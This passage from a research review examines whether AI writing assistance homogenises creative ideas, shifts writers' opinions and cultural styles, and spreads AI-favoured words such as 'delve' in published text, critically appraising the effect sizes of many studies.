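A separate group of 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had used AI. Compared with unaided stories, novelty ratings were 5.4% higher for writers with one AI idea and 8.1% higher for writers with up to five. The gains went mostly to people who had scored low on a creativity test beforehand, and the most creative writers gained almost nothing. Writers with AI ideas rated their own stories no higher than unaided writers rated theirs.

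On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of the other stories in its group rose by 0.87 points with one AI idea and 0.72 points with up to five. These increases are larger relative to the range of the unaided stories' scores, which was only 8.1 points. The embedding model's baseline is also high. Stories by unaided writers scored about 83 on average when compared with AI ideas on the same topic, although these writers had seen no AI ideas.

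Having more ideas to choose from hardly helped, perhaps because they all came from the same model and people asked for only 2.55 on average. Doshi and Hauser think writers anchored on the ideas they saw. Stories by people with access to AI ideas were about 5% closer to those ideas than unaided stories.

In a 2024 brainstorming study by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, summarised by Inoshita and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT each came up with more ideas, but different people's ideas were more alike because the model had suggested similar things to all of them. *New in Nature*, a summary from the Mack Institute at the University of Pennsylvania's business school, describes five brainstorming experiments in which ChatGPT significantly reduced the diversity of ideas in 37 of 45 comparisons. One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Among people who used ChatGPT, 94% of the ideas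 overlapped with someone else's, and nine people independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". None of the ideas from people without ChatGPT overlapped.

### How large is the effect on average?

The toy is probably an extreme example. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies comparing people working with generative AI to people working alone, and found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports the increase as d = 0.334, an effect size calculated in much the same way as g. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average AI-assisted piece is closer to its group than about 63% of unaided pieces are to theirs, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

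An earlier meta-analysis by Holzner and colleagues, *Generative AI and Creativity*, reported a much larger loss of diversity (g = −0.86), or about 81% on the same scale. Both analyses found a loss, but it was small in one and large in the other.

Studies may disagree partly because researchers divide by different standard deviations to calculate effect sizes. Suppose AI raises the average similarity between texts by 0.02. Similarities between individual pairs vary a lot, so their standard deviation might be 0.10, which gives an effect of 0.2. A text's average similarity to all the others varies much less. If that standard deviation is 0.03, the effect for the same texts is about 0.67. A pooled figure that mixes such measures is good evidence that the effect exists but a poor estimate of its size.

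The increase in similarity also depends on the task. De Rooij and Biskjaer sorted the experiments into four kinds: open-ended exercises such as listing uses for a paperclip, defined problems such as how to improve public transport, writing, and visual art (described in Dolan, 2026, *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*). The increase was largest for defined problems, and there was no strong evidence of differences among the other three.

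This is a little surprising, because Wenger and Kenett found that different models give very similar answers to the kind of open-ended exercise where assisted people converged less. People may rely on the model less when the task is easy. Someone listing uses for a paperclip can add several of their own to the model's list, but may have no better plan than the model's when asked to propose one for a bus network.

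### Does it matter whether the model supplies the idea?

In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) compared two kinds of help in one experiment. In March 2026, they recruited 644 people, including 318 native English speakers and 326 native speakers of 34 other languages. Each person wrote metaphors for a boring class, a disgusting meal, a terrible film and a messy room. Every answer consisted of a metaphor ("It feels like ...") and an explanation ("This is because ...").

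One group worked alone. In the AI ideation group, people first saw five metaphors with explanations by GPT-4o, which they could use, adapt or ignore. In the group Dong and Yakura call AI refinement, people wrote their own metaphor and then saw five possible explanations for it. To stop people from consulting another chatbot, the software ended the session of anyone who switched browser tabs or windows twice.

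The table shows how similar the metaphors, without their explanations, were to the average of the other metaphors on the same topic in the same group. Higher numbers mean less variety.

| Help from GPT-4o | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| Metaphors and explanations | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| Explanations only | 0.426 | 0.409 |

AI ideas clearly made the metaphors more alike. People who got only AI explanations wrote metaphors about as varied as those of people who worked alone, and the small difference could easily be due to chance.

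This second result is less impressive than it sounds. Writers in the refinement group came up with their own metaphors and GPT-4o only suggested explanations for them, so there was little reason to expect the metaphors to converge. The experiment shows that ideas don't converge when people commit to them before the model contributes, but testing whether the same holds for AI editing would require letting the model revise the metaphors too.

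The explanations did converge. When Dong and Yakura compared the metaphors together with their explanations, the refinement group's texts were significantly more alike than those of people without AI (by 0.046). They were at least as alike as the texts of people who had received AI metaphors (0.028 above the unaided group). Dong and Yakura conclude that refinement leaves ideas diverse and makes only their expression more uniform. But an explanation also contains an idea. Two people might compare a dull class to a long bus journey, one because it never seems to arrive and the other because everyone is asleep. If GPT-4o gives them both the first reason, a difference in ideas is lost as well as one in style. The embeddings mix style and content, so they can't show how much of each was lost.

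### Does AI erase what non-native speakers add?

Without AI, non-native speakers' metaphors were 0.024 further from the group's average than native speakers' were, and raters found them about as good. With AI ideas, the gap was 0.006. Dong and Yakura correctly say that AI ideation made the non-native speakers' contribution to diversity undetectable, but the experiment doesn't establish that the contribution fell. A direct test of whether AI ideas affected the two groups differently was not significant (p = 0.284), so the difference between the gaps could be chance.

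The score also compares each metaphor with the average for native and non-native speakers together. A group can be far from this average because its members differ from one another or because they share habits that the other group lacks. With 34 native languages represented, the first explanation seems more likely, but comparing non-native speakers only with each other would show which is correct.

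Non-native speakers with AI help could use it in their own language and have the model translate their answers into English. The 37% who did so produced slightly more varied metaphors than those who used English (0.421 against 0.427). Dong and Yakura report a significant trend of increasing variety from native speakers, to non-native speakers using English, to those using their own language, but most of it comes from the difference between native and non-native speakers. People also chose which language to use, so those who picked their own may have differed in other ways. Thinking in one's own language and translating late could plausibly preserve variety, but this is weak evidence that it does.

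### Who benefits from the model's ideas?

A panel of 351 people rated the metaphors on sliders from 0 to 100. AI ideas raised the ratings for aptness and quality of explanation by about 3 points for native speakers and 4 for non-native speakers. They also raised the ratings for novelty and surprise by about 5 points for native speakers, but not significantly for non-native speakers. In both groups, the gain in novelty was larger for the weakest metaphors than for the best.

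The pattern resembles Doshi and Hauser's finding that less creative writers gained most, and it creates the same social dilemma. When writers got help only with explanations, native speakers gained less in novelty and about as much in aptness and explanation quality, while non-native speakers gained little or nothing.

Dong and Yakura also had three models imitate the writers. They gave each model every participant's age, education, native language and other details, and asked it to do that person's tasks. Even with the best of the three, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the answers were much more alike than those of people who had used AI ideas, by about 0.10 on the scale in the table. Raising the temperature made the answers more varied only up to a point. One model became more varied than the others at the highest setting, but about one in seven of its words was gibberish.

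This gap is another reason not to treat text that a model wrote alone as evidence about people who write with one. People with access to the model's metaphors changed or ignored them often enough that their writing was far more varied than the model's.

### Do edited student essays converge in structure?

When AI edits a draft, the writer's ideas are already on the page, but the model can still change how they are developed. Inoshita and colleagues had GPT-5-mini revise student essays about car-free cities or the American electoral college, without the students taking part. They asked the model either to simply improve the essay, to strengthen the argument and add counterarguments, or to rewrite the essay "in your own way".

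The table shows how much the variance of GPT-5's scores (from 1 to 5) changed for five aspects of the essays' structure.

| Aspect of the essay | Improve | Strengthen argument | Rewrite freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Originality of structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Number and integration of viewpoints | +30% | +4% | +46% |
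| Movement between abstract and concrete | +36% | +41% | +31% |

The essays became more alike in cohesion and organisation whatever the instruction. Some of this is probably good for readers, because many of the least cohesive essays had fragmented paragraphs and grammatical errors. The loss of structural originality is less welcome. The average score of the 34 most originally organised essays fell from 2.86 to 2.05, while that of the least original rose from 1.00 to 1.72.

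Inoshita and colleagues emphasize depth of argument, which became more uniform under two instructions and much more varied under the third, which was to strengthen the arguments. They argue that a specific request makes the model respond to what each student wrote, so the essays' differences survive or grow. But the extra variety may have come from the model and have little to do with differences between the students. When GPT-5-mini wrote essays without student drafts, their depth scores had a standard deviation of 0.35, compared with 0.27 for the students' essays and 0.37 for the essays with strengthened arguments. If essays that were deeper before the edit were also deeper afterwards, that would support the researchers' explanation.

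The increase in the variety of viewpoint scores also needs careful interpretation, because the score measures how many viewpoints an essay has and how well it combines them, but not which viewpoints they are. If GPT-5-mini added the same objection about rural commuters to half of the essays on car-free cities, the scores would become more varied while the essays' content became more alike. The two aspects that became more varied overall were the least consistent across topics. Movement between abstract and concrete became more uniform in the essays about the electoral college, and the variety of viewpoint scores barely changed in those about car-free cities.

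None of the scores measures whether the essays came to share the same arguments, which is what most people mean when they worry that students will all think the same.

### Does the similarity last after people stop using AI?

If people absorb a model's habits of thought, their ideas should stay more alike when they work without it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *When ChatGPT is gone* with 61 students in China. Each day for a week, the students listed creative uses for a common object and solved a product-design problem. Half of them, chosen at random, had GPT-4 through ChatGPT on days 2 to 6. Nobody had it on day 1, on day 7, or 30 days later, when the students listed uses for a sponge. The table gives the average similarity between different students' lists of uses.

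| Day | Without ChatGPT throughout | ChatGPT on days 2–6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 2–6 (average) | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Liu and colleagues found that the students' gain in creativity disappeared as soon as they lost access to ChatGPT, but the former users' answers were still more alike at a 30-day follow-up.

The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. Most of the extra similarity disappeared on day 7, when the gap fell from about 0.13 to 0.03. On the design problem that day, the scores were 0.60 and 0.62. The evidence for a lasting effect comes mainly from the sponge task, where the gap was 0.06. It is odd that the gap was larger after a month than after a day, unless chance or the choice of object affected it. The reported p-value for the sponge task is no more than 0.001, but the result is much less certain if the test treated pairs of answers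 as independent.

There is better evidence that people pick up a model's words. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment with 496 people. After a short conversation with a chatbot, participants began to use words that it had used, and they continued to do so after an unrelated distraction task. But using a chatbot's words during an experiment is a much smaller change than thinking of different ideas a month later.

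De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that the similarity carried over in studies that gave people a new task after they had used AI. They call this evidence preliminary because there were few such studies. Padmakumar and He's experiment suggests otherwise, since people's own phrases were unaffected even while they were using the model. But their writers used each model for only two or three essays on average, and Padmakumar and He note that repeated use might have a different effect. A convincing test would follow several hundred people for months across many tasks.

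### When AI ideas make a group more varied

At least one large experiment found that heavy exposure to AI ideas increased the collective diversity of people's own ideas, the opposite of the usual result. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024) showed creative ideas to more than 800 people from over 40 countries, then asked each of them for an idea of their own. The examples came from earlier participants or ChatGPT, and the researchers varied how many were ChatGPT's. Light exposure to AI ideas didn't increase diversity, and heavy exposure didn't make individual ideas more creative.

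The difference probably comes mainly from the comparison groups. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, writers without AI saw no examples, so they started from their own memories and interests. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment, people without AI saw earlier participants' ideas, which can narrow someone's thinking just as a model's ideas can.

The second experiment also let ideas pass from one participant to the next. If each person sees only what earlier participants thought of, a popular idea can keep circulating. A model adds ideas from outside the group, even if those ideas resemble one another.

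A simple calculation shows how this can work. Suppose two people who borrow from the human examples end up with the same idea 30% of the time. Two people who borrow from the AI examples also match 30% of the time, but someone who borrows from the human examples matches someone who borrows from the AI ones only 5% of the time. If everyone borrows from the human examples, the chance that two people match is 30%. If half of them borrow from the AI examples instead, two random people come from the same half 50% of the time, so the chance is

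0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%

The AI ideas are no more varied than the human ones here, but adding them still makes the whole group more varied.

Participants in the two studies also got different kinds of help. Ashkinaze and colleagues' participants saw a few examples and then had to think of their own. Doshi and Hauser's writers asked the model for a starting point for the story they were about to write, which gave them more reason to follow it. People who ask a chatbot what to write, without seeing anyone else's ideas, are in much the same position as Doshi and Hauser's writers. People who come across AI ideas among many human ones, as on a discussion forum, are closer to Ashkinaze and colleagues' participants.

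Even in that setting, the benefit lasts only if people also keep drawing on human ideas. In the calculation, if everyone borrows from the AI examples, the chance that two people match returns to 30%.

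## Does AI assistance pull writers toward particular opinions and cultures?

Text written with AI often expresses an opinion differently from how its author would have, and a model instructed to favour one side can change what the author thinks. There is much less evidence that ordinary assistants make people's opinions more alike. AI suggestions can also weaken the differences between national writing styles.

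AI assistance could misstate writers' opinions, change those opinions, or make either the writing or the opinions more alike. Suppose three neighbours write to the council about closing a street to cars, and their support for the plan is 30, 55 and 80 out of 100. If a model's help makes their letters express support of 20, 60 and 95, the letters misstate their opinions and are further apart than those opinions, but nobody has changed their mind. If the neighbours' opinions instead become 40, 65 and 90, they have changed their minds but are no closer to agreement. They converge only if their letters or opinions move closer together, for example to 50, 55 and 60.

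### Does the text take a different position?

In a trial by Abdulhai and colleagues, 100 participants wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them, chosen at random, could use GPT-4o mini. Of those 55, the 28 light users said they had generated less than 40% of their text with the model, which the researchers checked against the chat transcripts. The other 27 were heavy users. GPT-4o labelled each essay as for, against or neutral.

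The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote without a model (p = 0.017). This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the unaided essays had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been. The paper's introduction describes this as a 70% change from taking a side to being neutral, which makes it sound as if most of the essays changed.

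Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice than the control group did, but they were just as satisfied with them and found the writing about as much of a struggle. Their essays relied more on statistics and expert opinion. Light users' ratings and essays were similar to the control group's.

Participants were given access to the model at random, but they chose how heavily to use it. People without a firm opinion may be more inclined to let a model write for them, and they might have written neutral essays anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem, but the difference would be much smaller. If light users took sides as often as the control group, a 68.9% rise in neutral essays among half of the people with access becomes a rise of about 34% among all of them. With a starting rate of 30%, the share of neutral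 essays would rise to about 40%, a difference that chance could easily produce in groups this small.

The trial also compares essays by different people. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the heavy users' essays failed to convey their actual opinions, but to show this, they would need to compare each essay with what its author thought.

A much larger experiment avoids both problems, and its result points the other way. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults about three political proposals each. For each proposal, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the participant's own paragraph, and participants edited the AI's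 paragraph until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 readers, who did not know that AI was involved, rated the paragraphs and their writers.

With AI, the same people came across as more extreme in their opinions, by 4.5 points out of 100, and more confident, by 7.8 points. They also seemed very slightly less open to changing their minds. These figures exclude the 16% of cases in which participants preferred their own paragraph, so they describe text people might really have sent.

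Participants edited the AI's paragraph in only 23% of cases, and usually changed little. They preferred it to their own in 63% of cases, and about half the time they said this was because it better reflected their opinion. But Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions with the writers' own answers to the same questions, and found the impressions less accurate with AI. Most writers also disliked the idea of AI making them seem more extreme.

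The distortion was smaller when the model had more input from the person. Across 20 scales, readers' impressions changed by an average of 10.5 points when the model had only the person's rating and 10.2 when it had their reasons. The change was 6.0 points when it improved a full paragraph and 4.8 when it rewrote one. This fits the evidence that editing usually preserves most of a draft, though an edit can occasionally reverse a claim.

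The extra extremity is hard to remove. In a follow-up experiment, telling the model to preserve the writer's position reduced it only from 7.4 to 6.2 points, a drop that could be due to chance. The researchers then had the model write ten versions and used a program trained on readers' ratings to pick the one closest to the writer's own position. This cut the effect to 3.4 points, but people then preferred the AI's paragraph in 49% of cases, down from 59%. Readers tend to see confident, clear writing as more extreme, so a version that sounds less extreme also loses some of the qualities people like.

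### Why would AI make some writers neutral and others extreme?

Both results may be right. The models in the British experiment were always given some statement of the writer's position and had to argue for it. Someone who asks a chatbot whether money leads to happiness hasn't given it a side to take, so it may well produce a balanced essay. If this explains both results, assistants strengthen the opinions writers state and write neutrally when writers state none. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning some writers to tell the model their opinion before it starts.

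The way each team measured opinion may also have contributed. GPT-4o may label hedged prose as neutral, while human readers may take fluent prose as a sign of strong conviction. In the British experiment, ratings of extremity and confidence correlated at 0.60.

Neither result shows a pull towards the political left or right. A stronger argument for either side counts as more extreme, and the classifiers that predicted "Democrat" more often after a rewrite were responding to wording rather than policies.

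Abdulhai and colleagues found some evidence in professional writing too, in peer reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Each paper had one review that a detection program classed as human-written and one that it classed as AI-generated. The AI-generated reviews gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the human ones. (The paper's abstract gives the difference as a full point, which doesn't match these averages.) The AI-generated reviews also commented less on clarity and more on reproducibility and scalability. The quality of the papers can't explain the difference, because both reviews in each pair are about the same paper. But reviewers who have a model write their reviews may be more lenient to begin with.

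### Can a model change what the writer thinks?

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others got suggestions from GPT-3 for continuing their text, and hidden instructions steered these suggestions in favor of social media for one group and against it for the other.

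Independent judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that it was good. The critical assistant had an equally large effect in the opposite direction.

The assistants also affected people's answers to a survey after the writing task. In the survey, 45% of those who had written with the assistant favourable to social media said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Both assistants shifted survey opinions by about 0.2 standard deviations, less than the shift of about 0.5 in the opinions expressed in the posts.

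Convenience explains part of the effect on the posts. On a scale from −1 to 1, posts moved by 0.38 when people finished in under 160 seconds and by 0.20 when they took four to six minutes. But on average, people wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, and only 11.5% were the model's sentences accepted unchanged.

Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who agreed with their assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, said its suggestions were unbalanced.

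Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes two later experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with 2,582 participants in total. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing. Some got autocomplete suggestions from a version of GPT-3.5 instructed to favour testing. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point more favourable to testing than those of people who wrote alone.

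Another group read a list of the model's arguments before writing without suggestions. The list had a weaker effect than the autocomplete, so new information can't fully explain the shift. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of people who accepted no suggestions. They chose to ignore the suggestions, so they aren't strictly comparable with the control group. But people who reject every argument for testing are probably more likely to oppose it, which would make the shift look smaller than it was.

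The other experiment, with 1,097 people, measured opinions weeks before the writing task. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking while GPT-4 gave slanted suggestions. Their opinions moved towards the position the suggestions supported, while the control group's did not.

Warnings didn't help. Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some people about the slant before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, and neither message reduced the shift. Röttger and colleagues showed writers pop-up messages about how AI can distort their writing, but these didn't make people edit the AI's paragraph more often or prefer it less.

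It isn't clear why writing with a slanted model changes opinions. People may infer what they think from what they have just written, or adjust their opinion to match it. The suggestions may also make one side's arguments come to mind more easily. The experiments measured opinions only in the short term, so the change may not last.

### What does this mean for ordinary assistants?

All of these models had instructions to take a side, and the slant was strong. In the social media experiment, 86% of the complete sentences that GPT-3 suggested supported the intended side and another 8% were balanced. Jakesch and colleagues had to repeat the hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, because otherwise the model supported the opposite view when a writer argued strongly for it. An ordinary assistant may therefore reinforce a strong opinion more often than it challenges one.

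In *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat and colleagues argue that seemingly neutral models influence writers in the same way, because they have political and moral biases and must choose which arguments and examples to offer. This is plausible, but a weaker slant should have a weaker effect. Suppose 60% of an ordinary assistant's suggestions on some topic favour one side and 40% favour the other, a difference of 20 percentage points. For the slanted GPT-3, the difference was at least 80 points. If the effect on opinion is proportional to the difference, it would be about 0.05 standard deviations for the ordinary assistant, compared with about 0.2 for the slanted GPT-3.

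A standard experiment would need more than 6,000 people in each group to reliably detect an effect that small. The effect would be invisible in any one person, but it could matter if one assistant pushed hundreds of millions of people in the same direction for years.

The experiments with slanted models don't settle whether this happens. The control group in the social media experiment had no assistant, so the comparison can't show the effect of an assistant without a slant. The British experiment used ordinary models, but it measured how readers saw the writers, not whether the writers changed their minds.

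But ordinary assistance can affect readers' opinions. In another of Röttger and colleagues' experiments, nearly 8,000 people rated their agreement with political proposals before and after reading a paragraph about each one. On a 100-point scale, AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.41 points further towards the writer's side than paragraphs people wrote alone. AI assistance makes arguments on every side more persuasive, so it favours a particular opinion only if one side uses AI more.

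### Do AI suggestions make Indian writing more American?

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write four short texts in English. The participants described their favourite food, public figure and festival, and wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half, chosen at random, got suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed. The researchers didn't tell the model to favour either culture.

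| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| How often a classifier correctly guessed the writer's country, all texts | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| How often it did so for the leave emails | 82.9% | 60.0% |
| Indian participants who chose an Indian public figure | 54% | 44% |

When people wrote emails with AI suggestions, the classifier did little better than chance at identifying the writer's country. The emails contained no dishes or festivals that would reveal the country, so the suggestions seem to have changed how people wrote as well as what they wrote about.

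The model's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a favourite food and Christmas for a festival. Participants mostly ignored these suggestions. Among the Indian participants, three of the 36 with AI chose sushi and none of the 24 without it did, while the share who chose Christmas was similar (14% with AI and 12.5% without). The descriptions differed more. Without AI, essays about the Hindu festival of Diwali often described worship and its religious meaning. With AI, they were more likely to mention sweets, presents and family gatherings, which would fit many festivals.

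Agarwal and colleagues argue that the influence ran mainly from American to Indian writing. AI made Indian texts more like those of Americans writing alone (effect size 0.22), and American texts more like those of Indians writing alone (0.12). The gap is small, and the significance tests treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent, although they come from only 118 people. The finding that the two groups' texts became more alike is more convincing than the one about direction, although the model's tendency to suggest pizza and Christmas makes a Western pull likely.

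The paper also says that AI brought greater efficiency gains to Americans, but Indians finished 35% faster with AI and Americans 30% faster, a difference that was not significant. The claim comes from a measure of productivity per suggestion, which divides a person's overall writing speed by the number of suggestions they accepted. Accepting more suggestions therefore lowers the score of someone who writes at the same speed. A person who writes 0.6 words per second scores 0.3 if they accept two suggestions and 0.15 if they accept four.

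Indian participants accepted 25% of the suggestions, compared with 19% for Americans, which tends to lower their score on this measure. They changed at least one suggestion in 63.5% of tasks, compared with 59.4% for Americans. This difference is a better sign that the suggestions suited them less, but it is small.

### Does the same thing happen in other languages?

In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) studied 86 Japanese and 89 American employees. Each person wrote three emails to their boss in their own language, asking a favour, disagreeing or refusing a task. They wrote the first without AI. For the other two, they could edit AI-generated drafts, one direct and the other indirect and apologetic.

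The researchers counted expressions that soften a message, such as apologies and polite requests. Without AI, Japanese participants used significantly more of them than Americans. The table shows how the number per 100 words changed when people used each draft.

| Writers | Direct draft | Indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American | −0.53 | +4.90 |

Each group's style changed a lot when the draft's style was foreign to the group and very little when it was familiar. On average, between 87% and 95% of the words in the final emails came from the draft, so people ended up close to the draft's style whatever their own style was, and those who already wrote that way changed less. This may explain the pattern without any special psychological cause.

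The table doesn't show what an ordinary assistant would do, because Sakai and colleagues chose drafts that differed as much as possible. It also includes only people who asked for a draft both times, which 97% of Japanese participants did but only 64% of Americans. Some of the Americans who never used a draft said they wanted to write something more genuine.

While the researchers were preparing the drafts, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all wrote much more indirectly in response to Japanese prompts than to English ones. Someone who uses AI to write to a Japanese boss in Japanese will therefore probably get a draft partly adapted to Japanese norms.

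The Indian participants wrote in English, so their language didn't show where they came from, but GPT-4o adapted its suggestions once their text mentioned something Indian. People who share a language with a larger or richer country may therefore be the most exposed to this kind of convergence when they write in it, though neither experiment tested this directly.

### Do writers end up agreeing?

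AI assistance can change people's opinions without making them much more alike. In the social media experiment, people who wrote alone were almost evenly split, with 35% saying social media was good for society, 33% saying it was not and 32% undecided. Two of them picked at random would give the same answer 33% of the time. Among people who used the favourable assistant, 45% said it was good. If the others were evenly split between the remaining answers, the chance of a match would rise only to 35%. The two assistants also pushed their users in opposite directions, so a society that used both could end up more divided.

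Ordinary assistants seem to make writers sound more alike while making their disagreements look larger. Röttger and colleagues found that readers' ratings of writers varied less with AI assistance on 22 of 29 attributes. The standard deviation of perceived confidence fell from 24.1 to 20.5, mostly because AI made hesitant writers seem much more confident but barely changed how confident the others seemed. But if a supporter and an opponent of the same proposal both seem more extreme, their positions look further apart.

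The most direct evidence that people converge on one position is the neutral essays about money and happiness, but the writers chose how heavily to use the model, so the result may partly reflect who the heavy users were. It is therefore still unclear whether ordinary assistants make people's opinions more alike. It is well established that models can change a writer's own opinion only when the models have a deliberate slant. There is good evidence that ordinary assistants change the opinion a text conveys, but it is mostly about how extreme and confident the writer seems, not which side they take.

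## Has published writing become more uniform since 2022?

Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, words typical of language models have become more common in scientific papers, in news in many languages and even in speech. There is much less evidence that texts have become more uniform overall. Some collections have become modestly more uniform, while others show no such change. The clearest rise in similarity was on a petition website that built an AI writing tool into its pages.

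### AI-favoured words in print

Kobak and colleagues (2025) looked for words that suddenly became more common in biomedical research than earlier trends would predict. They studied over 15 million abstracts from 2010 to 2024, according to Fitterer and colleagues. The words that surged during the pandemic were nouns such as "remdesivir", while those that surged after ChatGPT's release were style words such as "delve".

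The size of such a surge gives a minimum for the share of abstracts AI affected. If a word would normally appear in 2% of abstracts but appears in 5%, whatever caused the rise must have affected at least 3% of abstracts. The true share is probably higher, since affected abstracts don't all contain the word. *ChatGPT drives rise of ‘flowery language’ in journal abstracts*, in Times Higher Education, reports the study's estimate that AI affected at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024, or about 200,000 papers.

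Fitterer and colleagues counted words from Kobak's list in two samples of about 30,000 English news articles. These words rose from 0.230% of the text in 2018 to 0.347% in 2024, an increase of about 50%. Two random halves of a single year's articles differed by only 0.016 percentage points, so chance doesn't explain the rise.

The same thing has happened in other languages. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) gave GPT-4.1 mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences in each language and compared its continuations with the journalists' own. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's continuations and 16 of the journalists'. Juzek then took the 20 words the model overused most in each language and checked how common they were in real news before and after ChatGPT's release.

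Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became more common in 26 languages and rarer in eight. Their frequency rose by 15.1% on average, while that of comparison words, which the model and the journalists had used equally often, fell by 4.5%. The changes ranged from a 33.2% fall in Persian to an 88.9% rise in Romanian, and English was fairly typical with a 25.5% rise.

Such large differences between languages suggest that something besides AI also affected the counts. The news sites in the collection change from year to year, and the data consist of shuffled sentences with no record of their sources. If more business sites entered the Romanian collection after 2022, words like "innovative" would become more common even if no journalist changed style. The average is more trustworthy than the figure for any one language, though it depends on how many words are counted. With the 50 most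 overused words in each language instead of 20, the average rise was 9.9%.

Many of the overused words also had similar meanings across languages. Verbs for emphasizing or highlighting were on the list in 24 languages, and nouns for importance or priority in 20. Juzek notes that this doesn't mean the languages themselves are becoming more alike. The list depends on the model. GPT's word choices in English were closer to Claude Haiku's (a rank correlation of 0.85) than to Gemini's (0.46).

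### Why "delve" came and went

Some of these words have already become less common. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed the full text of 14,262 papers published between 1982 and 2026 at CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. The table shows how often two of the words appeared per 10,000 words.

| Word | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
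| delve | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| underscore | 0.12 | 0.83 | 1.23 |

Of 17 words that earlier research had linked to AI, 11 had more than doubled in use by 2024, but only six were still at double their old level in 2026. Papers that never mentioned language models also showed the rise, so it wasn't due to papers about chatbots that quoted their output.

Kosch and colleagues think that the notorious AI-favoured words fell because newer models stopped producing them. They doubt that authors were avoiding these words, because some fell while others stayed common. But avoidance would produce the same pattern, since an author who has read that "delve" is a sign of AI will delete it and leave "emphasize" alone. Under either explanation, a fall in these words doesn't mean that authors have stopped using AI.

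A rise in AI-favoured words doesn't always mean that writers are using AI. Yakura and colleagues, whose experiment found that people pick up words from a chatbot, also studied unscripted speech in academic podcasts. After ChatGPT's release, AI-favoured words became more common in the podcasts than in a synthetic control, which is an estimate of how common the words would have been without ChatGPT. Podcast guests don't usually run their conversation through a model, so some had probably picked up the words from things they had read or heard.

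If people imitate the style in speech, they probably do so in writing too. Some of the 200,000 biomedical abstracts may therefore come from people who had read a lot of AI-assisted prose but didn't use AI to write their own. Imitation is unlikely to explain most of such an abrupt rise, however, because people take time to pick up new habits.

None of this shows that texts have become more alike. If 5% of papers used to contain "underscore" and 30% now do, the chance that exactly one of two randomly chosen papers contains it has risen from 9.5% to 42%. By this measure, the spread of a new word makes papers more varied until half of them use it.

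### Did variety fall when ChatGPT arrived?

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, by Sourati and colleagues, provides the best-known evidence of narrowing in real writing. One part of the study uses 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 articles from the local news site Patch and 80,238 abstracts of computer science papers on arXiv. The researchers measured how much the texts' complexity scores varied in each month from January 2018 to November 2024, or to November 2023 for Patch. The same scores mostly became more uniform when models rewrote people's drafts.

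They then fitted this equation to each series:

variance = a + b × time + c × after + d × time since release

Here "after" is 0 before ChatGPT's release and 1 from then on. The trend before the release is b, any immediate jump is c, and the change in the trend is d. The last column of the table gives the result of a Granger test of whether the share of AI-written texts in past months helps predict the variance.

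| Texts | Earlier trend (b) | Immediate jump (c) | Change in trend (d) | Granger test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv abstracts | −0.0008 | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.0014 | p = 0.036 |
| Patch articles | +0.0003 | −1.41 | −0.0022 | p = 0.114 (not significant) |
| Reddit stories | −0.0002 (not significant) | +0.42 (not significant) | −0.0021 | p = 0.002 |

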